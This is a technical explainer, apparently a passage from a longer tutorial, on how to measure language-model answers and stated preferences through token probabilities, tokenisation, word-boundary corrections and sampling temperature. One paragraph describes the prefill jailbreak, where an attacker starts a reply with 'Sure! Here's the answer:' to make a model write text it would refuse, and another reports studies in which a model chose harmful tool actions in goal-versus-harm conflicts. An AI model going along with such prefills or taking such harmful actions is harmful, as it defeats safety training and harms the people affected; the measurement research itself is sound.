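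There are still good reasons to renormalise. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that the total probability on the answer labels depended heavily on how well a model had understood the task, so raw label probabilities were misleading measures of confidence, while renormalised ones were meaningful. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, using calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The choice changed the error by 0.149 on average, and by 0.247 with three worked examples in the prompt. In the most extreme case, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after renormalising.

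Cappelletti and colleagues found that a low option mass can go with either good or bad rankings. On SciQ, a science test, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token was a valid letter for only 2.4% of questions, yet the highest-ranked letter was correct for 97.1% of all questions. Gemma-2-9B's highest-ranked letter was correct for only 31.8% of questions on the same test, not far above guessing, although the model scored 98.3% once its reply started with a suitable prefix. A question about a favourite instrument has no answer key, so a researcher couldn't tell whether the ranking was good or bad.

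A well-designed prompt can remove most of the problem. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which reads decisions from option letters, the average next-token probability outside the letters was at most 0.7% on every test set, so renormalising changes almost nothing. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, raised the option mass by listing the choices in the prompt and adding even one worked example. This didn't always make the answers more accurate, and in an opinion survey an example can distort the answers, as the copied "C" shows.

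The renormalised winner can differ from the answer the model would write, even when the option mass is high. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* gives an example in which one option has two token variants, each with a probability of 0.25, and another has a single token with 0.40. Adding the variants makes the first option the winner, at 0.50, but software that always takes the likeliest token would write the second option.

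### Are written answers more stable?

If small changes in wording alter one measure more than the other, that is some evidence about which is more trustworthy. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Look at the Text* with four models on MMLU. They introduced typos, swapped letters and words, reordered the options, and measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is zero when a model gives the same answer every time.

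| Model | First token and text disagree | Entropy after reordering, first token | Entropy after reordering, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers varied less than first-token answers in every model except Mistral, where the two measures seldom disagreed. Adding three options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know") had an even larger effect. In the Llama 2 and Gemma models, the share of first-token answers that changed reached nearly 70%, far more than for written answers. Wang and colleagues also tried PriDe, which estimates a model's bias towards particular letters and corrects for it. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, written answers were still less biased than the corrected first-token answers.

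Stability alone is weak evidence, though. A model that refuses every question is perfectly stable, and Llama 2 7B's written answers to the moral scenarios showed no bias towards any letter because the model refused all 895. The accuracy figures are more persuasive. Gemma 7B answered 50.8% of MMLU questions correctly in writing and 30.2% by first token, and stable refusals can't explain why the written answers were more accurate.

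### Answer prefixes and restricted vocabularies

A researcher can start the model's reply with an answer prefix so that the first generated token is the answer, and then doesn't need to read the rest of the reply. Evaluators borrowed this technique from attacks on safety training, in which an attacker starts the reply with words such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" so that the model continues with text it would otherwise refuse to write.

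Cappelletti and colleagues tested the prefix "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" on eight models and 14 multiple-choice tests. The prefix raised every model's average accuracy, with gains ranging from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 points for Gemma-2-9B. Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt was less reliable and lowered some scores.

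The prefix also made the most likely token a valid option letter more often, but the effect varied. On MMLU, the share rose from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4. On Social IQa, a test of social reasoning, it fell slightly for Mistral-Nemo-12B, from 56.5% to 53.9%. A study that uses a prefix therefore still needs to report the option mass after it.

A prefix limits the measurement to replies that begin with it, so the result may not describe free replies in general. Suppose the prefix is "My favourite instrument is the". At a temperature of 1, the probability of "cello" after those words equals the cello's share of the free replies that begin with exactly those words. If only one free reply in 200 begins that way, the probability doesn't describe the other 199, which may decline to answer or discuss several instruments. Higher accuracy on a factual test doesn't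 show that the subset is representative, because such a test measures what the model can answer, while a measure of stated preference should reflect what it does answer.

A restricted vocabulary excludes every token that doesn't belong to a listed option. At a single position, this is the same as renormalising the options' probabilities to add up to one, because the software removes the other logits before it applies the softmax. Every option gets a value, even one that a top-20 list would have left out, but the restriction hides what the model would otherwise have written. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) notes that restricting the choice of the top token makes it impossible to check whether the model's own top token was an option, although the option mass can still be measured.

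*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from language models, using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated answers. Each prompt described a person, and the model had to predict that person's answer to a political question from one of four American and German surveys. The study presented the answer options in four formats, either spelled out or labelled with letters, and in the original or reverse order. It measured how well a model's answers agreed across the formats, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

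| Method | 7–8B models | 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token after the prefix "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| First token with a restricted vocabulary | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Restricted choice: a short structured answer that can contain only a listed option | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Open answer, then classified | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The prefix hardly helped. Restricting the vocabulary helped only the larger models, probably in part because it gives a probability to options that are otherwise missing. But the rows don't all cover the same runs, because Ahnert and colleagues left out runs in which more than 10% of answers were invalid.

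The 0.76 for classified open answers is less impressive than it looks, because changing the order or labels of the options had less opportunity to affect the result. The model didn't see the options when it wrote its answer, only when it classified that answer afterwards. Restricted choice, which reached 0.74, is a fairer comparison because its prompt did list the options. It combines an answer prefix with a restricted vocabulary, since the software supplies the fixed parts of the structured answer and allows only listed options in the remaining slot. The prompt also asks for exactly that structure, so the fixed text follows more naturally from it than a prefix written by the researcher would.

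Restricted choice also predicted real people's answers better. On the three voting surveys, it raised the average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.15 to 0.24 over first-token probabilities, while the prefix raised it by 0.01 to 0.07. Ahnert and colleagues advise against token-probability methods for simulating surveys. Their results don't directly show which method best captures a model's own stated preference, because the models were predicting other people's answers. But answers that change with the order of the options would be a problem in either kind of study.

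### When the token does predict the response

Jaipersaud and Creager found that token probabilities predicted sampled behaviour almost perfectly in one setting. They used 252 goal-versus-harm conflicts of the kind described earlier, again with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In the first stage, the model answered with either a label for the harmful action or a label for refusal. In the second, it had to act by calling one of two tools.

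To measure how far the first stage determined the second, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted each label into the conversation in turn and sampled what the model did next. It took the harmful action about 98.1% of the time after the harmful label and 3.4% of the time after the refusal label. If $w$ is the renormalised probability of the harmful label, the overall rate of harmful action is then

$$P(\text{harmful action}) \approx 0.034\,(1 - w) + 0.981\,w = 0.034 + 0.947\,w$$

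A label probability of 0.50 thus predicts a rate of 0.51. Letting the two constants vary between conflicts barely improved the predictions.

This is good evidence that a first-token probability can predict a longer response, but the task made agreement easy. The model's choice was already in the conversation when it acted, and it had only two tools. For 197 of the 252 conflicts, the results were close to 0 or 1, where a small shift in the model's inclination changes them little. A free reply about a favourite instrument has none of these constraints.

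The agreement weakened when Jaipersaud and Creager placed 94 of the conflicts in fuller fictional scenarios and changed only the form of the response. The harmful label had an average probability of 37.5% in a forced choice, but the model chose the harmful action in 47.8% of free-text replies and 73.8% of tool calls. Excluding "neither" replies, which the forced choice doesn't allow, raised those shares to 52.1% and 84.9%.

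Adding the scenario also changed the label probabilities. On Jaipersaud and Creager's fitted line, a harmful-label probability of 0.99 in the short prompt corresponds to about 0.08 in the full scenario. The ranking of the conflicts changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two versions. For this one model, then, a short forced choice predicted which conflicts were more likely to lead to harm better than it predicted how often harm would occur.

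## How does tokenisation change the target's score?

An option letter such as "A" is normally one token, so its score is one number. A word may be several tokens, and researchers combine their probabilities in different ways. Two common methods can rank the same pair of instruments in opposite orders.

Suppose a researcher starts the model's reply with the answer prefix "My favourite instrument is the". The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, has no single token for "cello" or "clarinet". It splits "cello" into " c" and "ello", and "clarinet" into " c" and "larinet". The word "piano" has its own token, " piano". (In most current vocabularies, the space before a word is part of the word's first token.) After the prefix, the model gives " c" a probability of 0.05 and " piano" 0.10. After " c", it gives "ello" 0.6 and "larinet" 0.4.

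| Target | First token only | All tokens, summed log probability | All tokens, mean log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cello | 0.05 | −3.51 (probability 0.03) | −1.75 (equivalent to 0.17) |
| clarinet | 0.05 | −3.91 (probability 0.02) | −1.96 (equivalent to 0.14) |
| piano | 0.10 | −2.30 (probability 0.10) | −2.30 (equivalent to 0.10) |

The first token alone doesn't distinguish the cello from the clarinet. Both score 0.05, and two-fifths of the cello's score comes from replies that would name the clarinet. The other two columns use every token, but they rank the cello and the piano differently. The piano scores 0.10 in both, while the cello scores 0.03 in one and 0.17 in the other.

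### Summed and mean log probabilities

The summed log probability is the logarithm of the full-string probability defined earlier. That probability is how often the model would write the target next if it continued the prefix many times at a temperature of 1. It would write the cello 3 times in 100 and the piano 10 times in 100.

The mean log probability divides that sum by the number of tokens, $m$:

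$$\bar{\ell}(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(t_j \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

For the cello, the mean log probability per token is (−3.00 − 0.51)/2 = −1.75. Exponentiating this gives 0.17, the geometric mean of 0.05 and 0.6. This figure measures how predictable the target's tokens are on average, each given those before it, and is not the frequency of any outcome among the continuations.

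The mean also depends on how the tokeniser splits the word. If the vocabulary had a single token for " cello" with a probability of 0.03, the model would write the word as often as before, but the mean would fall from 0.17 to 0.03 and the piano would come first. Long words with nearly certain endings gain the most. If the first token of a five-token word has a probability of 0.001 and the other four are practically certain to follow, the word's mean is equivalent to about 0.25. This is higher than anything in the table, although the model would write the word once in a thousand continuations.

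Researchers adopted the mean because it often picks the right answer in multiple-choice tests where the answers differ in length. Every extra token can only lower the sum, so summing favours short answers. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) compared the two scores on GPT-2 and GPT-3. With the largest GPT-3, the mean scored 77.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, and the sum scored 57.6%. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the mean scored 67.0% and the sum scored 73.5%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the mean suits HellaSwag because GPT-2 wrote the wrong answers and they read oddly, so a score for average predictability helps identify them. That is a reason to use the mean for judging whether a sentence is well formed, but it has little to do with how often a model would name an instrument.

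The mean log probability is easier to defend when a study compares the same answers under two conditions, because any fixed advantage from how an answer splits into tokens cancels. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Recompute or Reuse?* with 16 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each model saw a new image together with its own earlier reasoning about a different one. The researchers took the mean log probability of the answer that fitted the new image and subtracted that of the old answer. Deleting the evidence from the old reasoning moved this difference towards the new answer by 2.01 more, on average, than deleting an equal length of other text. In freely written replies, the share giving the new answer was 44 percentage points higher after deleting the evidence than after deleting the other text.

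The two results are in the same direction for all 16 models, but the size of one does not reliably predict the size of the other. For example, the instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B had the largest shift in log probability (3.15) but the smallest rise in new answers (25 points).

### Leading spaces, capitals and the start of a reply

A tokeniser treats " cello", "cello", " Cello" and "Cello" as four different strings. They may have different token IDs and even split into different numbers of tokens, so a word that is one token in the middle of a sentence may be two at the start.

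Which form of the target to score depends on where it appears. After the prefix "My favourite instrument is the", the form to score has a leading space. At the start of a reply, the target follows a marker that opens the model's turn, often with a line break after it, and most models then begin with a capital letter and no space. A researcher who looks up " cello" at that position may find a probability near zero even if the model answers "Cello" every time. Llama 2 was an exception because it began its replies with a separate space token, so the whole word came one position later.

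A space at the end of an answer prefix causes a similar error. If the prefix is "My favourite instrument is the ", with a space after "the", the tokens " c" and " piano" would each add a second space. The model would have to continue with "piano" without a leading space, a token that rarely follows a lone space in its training text. The usual remedy is to leave the final space off the prefix. Printing the tokens of a few sampled replies also shows which form the model writes.

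Many researchers add the probabilities of several forms of an answer instead of choosing one. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, asked models to complete sentences, such as one about drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. For the answer "red", they added the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, did the same for "Yes" with and without a leading space in their tests of 12 open-weight models.

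The addition has to use probabilities, not logarithms. If two forms have log probabilities $a$ and $b$, the combined score is

$$\log\left(e^{a} + e^{b}\right)$$

If two forms of the target have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, their combined probability is 0.04, which has a natural logarithm of −3.22. Adding the logarithms instead would give −8.11, the logarithm of the product, 0.0003. The probabilities can be added only if the forms are mutually exclusive, and a fair comparison of the cello and the piano must use the same set of variants for both.

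Lovering and colleagues call their list imperfect because a model can continue a sentence grammatically in many other ways. On the marble questions, the listed forms of both colours together received 99% of the probability in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b, but only 54% in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.1. In the base versions of eight open models, which had no instruction tuning, the total ranged from 30% to 54%.

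### Where the target ends

The full-string probability covers every reply that begins with the target's tokens, including replies in which those tokens start a longer word. For example, if a tokeniser splits " bassoon" into " bass" and "oon", the probability of " bass" includes all the replies that continue with "oon".

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, give the example "I was a matron in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the word's probability is the probability of " mat" times the probability that "ron" follows it. "Matron" therefore can't score higher than "mat", although "I was a mat in France" is a much stranger sentence.

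They also prove that such scores can add up to more than 1 across the possible next words, which probabilities cannot do. Suppose a model is certain to write the token " mat" and then the token "ron". Multiplying token probabilities gives "mat" and "matron" a probability of 1 each, for a total of 2, although only one of them can be the next word.

The same problem can affect a list of answer options. Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that the options' probabilities cannot total more than 1 if no option is the beginning of another. In existing tests, they found that at most 24 of 1,140 questions from MMLU and 5 of 500 from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, violated this condition. Many of the MMLU cases were numbers, and whether "2" begins "200" depends on the tokeniser. Someone who chooses their own list of instruments has to check it for such overlaps, since "bass", "bassoon" and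 "bass guitar" could appear together.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction, and Oh and Schuler arrived at the same one at about the same time. It applies to vocabularies that mark the beginning of a word, usually with a leading space, as GPT models do. In such a vocabulary, a word is finished only when the next token starts a new one or ends the text. Call the set of tokens that can do this $B$. Let $c$ be the tokens of the context and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ the tokens of the word $w$. The probability that the next word is exactly $w$ is a ratio:

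$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{P(c, \text{ then } t_1, \dots, t_m, \text{ then a token in } B)}{P(c, \text{ then a token in } B)}$$

The numerator requires the target to end where it should. The denominator requires the same of the last word in the context. Expanding both into one-step probabilities, the probability of $c$ appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

$$P(w \mid c) = \underbrace{\prod_{j=1}^{m} P(t_j \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})}_{\text{full-string probability}} \times \frac{\sum_{b \in B} P(b \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_m)}{\sum_{b \in B} P(b \mid c)}$$

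The denominator matters because the final "the" in "My favourite instrument is the" might not be a complete word. If the vocabulary has a token "remin", the model could add it to form "theremin".

Suppose that the model puts 0.98 of its probability on tokens in $B$ after the prefix, and that " bass" has a probability of 0.04. After " bass", half the probability goes to "oon" and half to tokens in $B$. The corrected probability of "bass" is 0.04 × 0.5/0.98, or about 0.02, which is about half the uncorrected figure. For the cello, suppose that 0.97 of the probability after "ello" is on tokens in $B$, with the rest on endings such as the "s" of "cellos". The correction then lowers the probability only from 0.0300 to 0.0297. The correction takes little extra computation, because the model computes the distributions it needs in the same pass that scores the target.

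A researcher still has to decide which tokens belong in $B$. It should normally include punctuation and line breaks as well as tokens that begin with a space, because otherwise "cello." and "cello," don't count as the word "cello". Pimentel and Meister treat the first word of a text separately, since it usually has no leading space. When the target opens a chat reply, no unfinished word comes before it, so no denominator is needed if openings with and without a space both count.

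A word boundary excludes "bassoon" but not "bass guitar" or "bass clarinet", in which "bass" is a complete word. Excluding those requires a stricter end marker, such as a full stop or the end of the reply. But a stricter marker also excludes more genuine answers. For example, a score that requires the reply to end after "cello" excludes "cello, because it sounds like a voice".

The correction has had modest effects in linguistics, where researchers use word probabilities to predict how long people take to read each word. Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses and found significant differences in the measurements but reached the same conclusions. On two collections of reading times, they found that the correction slightly improved predictions. Oh and Schuler found that it made them worse, and suspect that the results differ because the two studies used different statistical models.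 The effects are small partly because the correction mostly moves probability between neighbouring words, as each word's numerator is the next word's denominator. A preference study scores only one word, so nothing offsets the change, and a target like "bass" can lose half its score.

### Several words for the same answer

No boundary rule helps when the model uses another word for the same instrument. Suppose that after the prefix the model gives "violin" 0.06, "fiddle" 0.05 and "piano" 0.10. "Piano" is the most probable word, but the violin is the more probable instrument because its two names total 0.11. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Strings with the same meaning share a fixed amount of probability, so an answer with many common names can rank below one with a single name.

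Their main example is the question of what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The listed options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may well favour a bath but put most of the probability for that answer on "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so that "puddle" outscores "whirlpool bath".

If a researcher could list every synonym, adding their probabilities would solve the problem, just as it does for capitals and spaces. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a complete list is rarely available. Holtzman and colleagues instead divide an answer's probability by how likely the same answer is after a short, neutral piece of text:

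$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral text})}$$

For a question that begins "The bar closed because", the neutral text is just "because". A rare phrase has a low probability after both the full question and the neutral text, so its rarity largely cancels. Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on 16 test sets drawn from 13 datasets, and this score was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of them, depending on the model's size.

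Holtzman and colleagues tested their explanation by reversing the questions. They scored "the bar closed" after each of the causes "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", rather than scoring the causes after "The bar closed because". The scored string is then the same each time, so synonyms can't compete. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the scored string's log probability from about −16 to −20 in the original direction, but left it at about −12 in the reversed one.

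That example illustrates the mechanism well, but the accuracy figures support it less clearly. If competition between synonyms held back plain probability scoring, reversing the questions should have made that scoring more accurate. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one, and fell for three, including the largest, where it dropped from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which could hide a benefit. It is also possible that dividing by the neutral probability helps for other reasons.

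For a question about preferences, the division changes what the score means. Suppose that after the neutral text "The instrument is the", the model gives "piano" 0.20 and "cello" 0.02. The corrected scores are 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 for the piano and 0.03/0.02 = 1.5 for the cello. The cello now leads because mentioning a favourite makes "cello" more likely and "piano" less likely. This score may interest someone who suspects that the piano leads only because it is a common word, but it doesn't estimate how often the model names either instrument. Very rare words can also win easily, since an instrument that goes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 scores 10. Wiegreffe and colleagues raise the related objection that the division lowers the score of any answer that is popular across many questions. If a model favours the piano in nearly every context, this method removes some of the preference it is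 supposed to measure.

### When competition can't change the winner

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to limit how much surface form competition could matter without listing any synonyms. Probability that the listed options lose to synonyms must lie outside the list, so it can't exceed 1 minus the option mass. And it can't change the winner if

$$1 - \text{option mass} < P(\text{first option}) - P(\text{second option})$$

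If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be 0.45, still short of 0.55.

For an open question about instruments, this test is usually inconclusive. In the first example, the cello and the piano differ by only 0.07, and their option mass is 0.13, which leaves 0.87 outside the list. Most of that 0.87 probably belongs to guitars, violins and other instruments, not to synonyms, but the inequality can't distinguish them. The inequality is much more useful when the prompt lists the permitted answers. When the prompt listed the choices and included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models on each of three tests.

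Raising the option mass therefore removes one source of error, but its effect on accuracy varies between models. Wiegreffe and colleagues varied the number of worked examples and the format, and found that option mass and MMLU accuracy rose together in FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, with a rank correlation of 1.00. The correlation was −0.84 in GPT-3 curie, a smaller model without instruction tuning. Curie and OPT 30B, which also lacks instruction tuning, were most accurate when the prompt showed only the question, even though their option mass was lowest then.

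A further experiment helps to explain why option mass and accuracy can differ. When the prompt listed the choices but left out the question, the average option mass on MMLU rose from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised the mass by only about 3 percentage points but accuracy by about 12. So most of the option mass reflected the words shown in the prompt, and a model can put nearly all its probability on the permitted words without using the question. The six models in this study are from 2023 or earlier, so the exact figures won't carry over to current ones, but a high option mass is still no evidence that the choice among the options is meaningful.

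Dividing by the neutral probability raised accuracy when models saw only the question, but generally lowered it for the two strongest models when the prompt also listed the choices. A researcher who can list the instruments in the prompt therefore has little reason to divide by the neutral probability, although listing them turns an open question into a forced choice.

### Several token sequences for the same string

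A single spelling can have more than one token sequence. If the vocabulary contains " c", "ello", " cell" and "o", the model can write " cello" as " c" + "ello" or as " cell" + "o". A tokeniser always encodes a given text as the same sequence, called the canonical one, and nearly everyone scores only that sequence. But the model can produce the others during generation, so the string's true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its token sequences.

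The number of sequences grows exponentially with length. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count more than $10^{267}$ sequences for their own abstract under Llama 2's vocabulary. They prove that computing the exact sum is #P-hard by encoding a logical formula, much as Pachet and Roy did for reply length. Even finding the single most likely sequence is NP-hard, so no fast general method for it is known.

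These results are about long strings. For a short string such as " cello", a researcher can quickly score every possible token sequence. The string has six characters and so five places to cut it, which gives at most 32 sequences, and only those made entirely of tokens in the vocabulary count.

The sum is seldom much larger than the canonical term. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated it for passages of 800 tokens, using GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. Including the alternative sequences usually changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5%. The change was larger for some kinds of text, at about 1.3% for Basque and 2% for transcribed speeches. A change of 0.5% in the cello's log probability of −3.51 would raise its probability from 0.0300 to about 0.0305.

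That is an average over long passages, and single words can differ from it. On Wikipedia text, Chirkova and colleagues' sampling method chose the canonical sequence with a probability above 0.999 for 90% of words. For 0.7% of words, such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", the probability was below 0.5. The canonical sequence is probably enough for "cello" and "piano", but rarer names such as "theorbo" and "nyckelharpa" need checking.

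Geh and colleagues found strings whose canonical token sequence is not the most probable one. Google's Gemma splits " tongueless" into " tong", "uel" and "ess", and this canonical sequence has 47% of the string's probability, while the more natural split into " tongue" and "less" has 52%. "Hypnopaturist" is a more extreme case. Its canonical sequence has 0.04% of the probability and another has 99.5%, so the usual score would be about 2,500 times too low.

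Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that canonical scores for all possible strings can add up to less than 1, because some probability always goes to non-canonical sequences. They propose rescaling the canonical scores to add up to 1. This preserves the ratio between the scores of any two complete replies, so if the only possible replies were "Cello" and "Piano", the same one would still lead by the same ratio.

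Sampling avoids the problem of alternative token sequences if the researcher searches the decoded text rather than the list of tokens. When decoded, " c" plus "ello" and " cell" plus "o" both become " cello", so a substring test counts both. The test still misses synonyms, so a search for "violin" doesn't count a reply that uses "fiddle" instead.

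## What does temperature do to each measure?

The worked examples so far have used a temperature of 1. Researchers often choose another setting, and some use 0 to get the same reply every time. Changing the temperature changes the mention rate, sometimes a lot, but doesn't change a log probability computed from the unscaled logits. The two measures can therefore agree at one temperature and disagree at another.

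Dividing every logit by $T$ has the same effect as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

$$P_T(x) = \frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_v P(v)^{1/T}}$$

If the model has only two possible tokens, "Cello" and "Piano", this simplifies further. Let $d$ be the cello's logit minus the piano's. The cello's probability is then the sigmoid function of $d/T$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

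A cello probability of 60% at $T = 1$ means odds of 1.5 to 1, so $d$ is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. The table compares this slight lead with a much larger one.

| Temperature | Cello's share, $d = 0.405$ | Cello's share, $d = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 82% |
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 100% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 100% |

The cello leads at every temperature, because dividing $d$ by a positive number can't change its sign. But near zero a slight lead looks the same as an overwhelming one. (The formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$ itself, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the likeliest token.)

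Even a high temperature makes little difference to sampled answers when the top answer's logit is far above the others. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) collected word associations from three models and found that one of them, a Qwen model, varied its answers very little even at a temperature of 2. The paper attributes this to such a gap in logits. For example, a top answer whose logit is 10 higher than that of its only rival would still be sampled 99.3% of the time at that temperature.

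Written answers don't always follow the two-option formula. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), a model had to name the single best album, and it only ever named two. The more common one, *The Dark Side of the Moon*, made up 90% of answers at a temperature of 0.8, 88% at 1.3 and 82% at 2.0. Given the 90% at 0.8, the formula predicts 79% at 1.3 and 71% at 2.0. Sampling error may explain part of the gap, but the formula also describes a choice made at one token, and an album title takes several.

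### From one token to a whole reply

In the running example, "Cello" opens 4% of replies and the mention rate is 27.6%. Suppose the software samples the first token at a temperature of 0.5 and the rest of the reply at 1. This squares each first-token probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Opening token | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 0.5$ | Chance of a mention given the opening | Product at $T = 0.5$ |
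|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60 | 0.839 | 0.20 | 0.168 |
| My | 0.25 | 0.146 | 0.40 | 0.058 |
| The | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Cello | 0.04 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.004 |
| Piano | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.000 |
| other | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.232 |

The probability that a reply opens with "Cello" falls from 4% to 0.37%. The mention rate falls less, from 27.6% to about 23%, because most mentions come from replies that begin with "I", and those replies become more common.

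Real software applies the same temperature at every step, so the chances of a mention after "I" and "My" change as well. The opening probabilities don't show whether those chances rise or fall. Suppose every reply that begins with "I" goes on to name one instrument, and the cello has a probability of 0.20 at that point. If eight other instruments have 0.10 each, a temperature of 0.5 raises the cello's probability to 0.33. If the piano has 0.40 and four others have 0.10 each, the same temperature lowers it to 0.17. If the other rows of the table stay the same, the overall mention rate is about 34% in the first case and 20% in the second. At a temperature of 0, the model has only one possible reply, so the mention rate is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

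Temperature can change which instrument leads if the names take more than one token. Suppose that after the prefix "My favourite instrument is the", the model gives " piano" 0.30, " c" 0.40 and three other instruments 0.10 each, and that " c" continues as "ello" or "larinet" with the same probabilities as before, 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the piano leads the cello by 30% to 24%. At 0.5, " c" rises to 0.57 and "ello" to 0.69, so the cello leads by 40% to 32%. The cello benefits from sharing a first token with the clarinet, because their combined probability makes " c" the most likely first token.

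This reversal can't happen if the temperature applies to the probabilities of whole answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that this scaling keeps answers in the same order and never makes an impossible answer possible. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 would give the piano 44% and the cello 28%. Ordinary generation doesn't work this way because the software would need the probability of every possible answer to rescale any of them.

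### High temperatures and truncation

Temperatures above 1 raise the probability of unlikely tokens relative to likely ones, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. In the running example, the "other" openings have a total probability of 0.01. If 10,000 tokens share it equally, their total rises to 40% at a temperature of 1.5 and to 84% at 2. At a temperature of 2, most replies would therefore begin with a more or less arbitrary token.

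Some models do break down in this way. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) studies problems with many valid solutions. In a test on some of these problems, raising the temperature by 0.5 cut the share of valid answers by 87 percentage points for OLMo and 91 points for gpt-oss-20b, but made no difference for Qwen3-1.7B. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked models for ratings at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The distributions of ratings changed little in practice, but one model, Phi, became so verbose at the higher temperatures that it stopped giving scores. A substring test counts a garbled reply as not mentioning the cello, so the mention rate can fall at high temperatures even if the model still ranks the instruments the same way.

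Software often prevents this by truncating the distribution before drawing a token. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

Truncation can remove the target as well as nonsensical tokens. In the running example, a top-k of 4 or a top-p of 0.93 leaves only "I", "My", "The" and "Piano" as possible first tokens. "Cello" can no longer open a reply, although its log probability in the full distribution is still −3.22. If truncation affects only the first token, the mention rate falls from 27.6% to 24.8%.

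The effect of top-p also depends on whether the software applies it before or after temperature. If a temperature of 0.5 comes first, "I" and "My" together have 98% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.93 removes every other opening. If top-p comes first, four openings remain. Sampling reproduces the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1 with truncation switched off. With any other settings, the mention rate depends on those settings as well as the model, so a researcher has to report all of them.

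### Scaled and unscaled log probabilities

The log probability of "Cello" as the first token is −3.22 at any sampling temperature if the software computes it from the unscaled logits. But software may record log probabilities after applying the temperature, in which case a temperature of 0.5 would give −5.59. If the software recorded them after applying a top-k of 4, it would return negative infinity or omit the token.

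To check whether log probabilities are scaled by temperature, a researcher can send the same prompt at two temperatures, with truncation off, and compare the values for the first token. Unscaled values stay the same, while the gap between any two tokens' scaled values is inversely proportional to the temperature. For "Cello" and "Piano", the scaled gap is 0.22 at a temperature of 1 and 0.45 at 0.5.

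Multiplying a scaled gap by the temperature recovers the original one, so even a short list of scaled values is enough to compare two tokens. Recovering the probability of a single token is harder, because the formula needs a sum over the whole vocabulary:

$$P(x) = \frac{P_T(x)^{T}}{\sum_v P_T(v)^{T}}$$

Requesting log probabilities at a temperature of 1 with no truncation avoids the problem.

This kind of check is also useful because companies that host models don't always apply the temperature a user requests. Parikh therefore treats the variety of a model's repeated answers as a rough indicator of the temperature actually in use.

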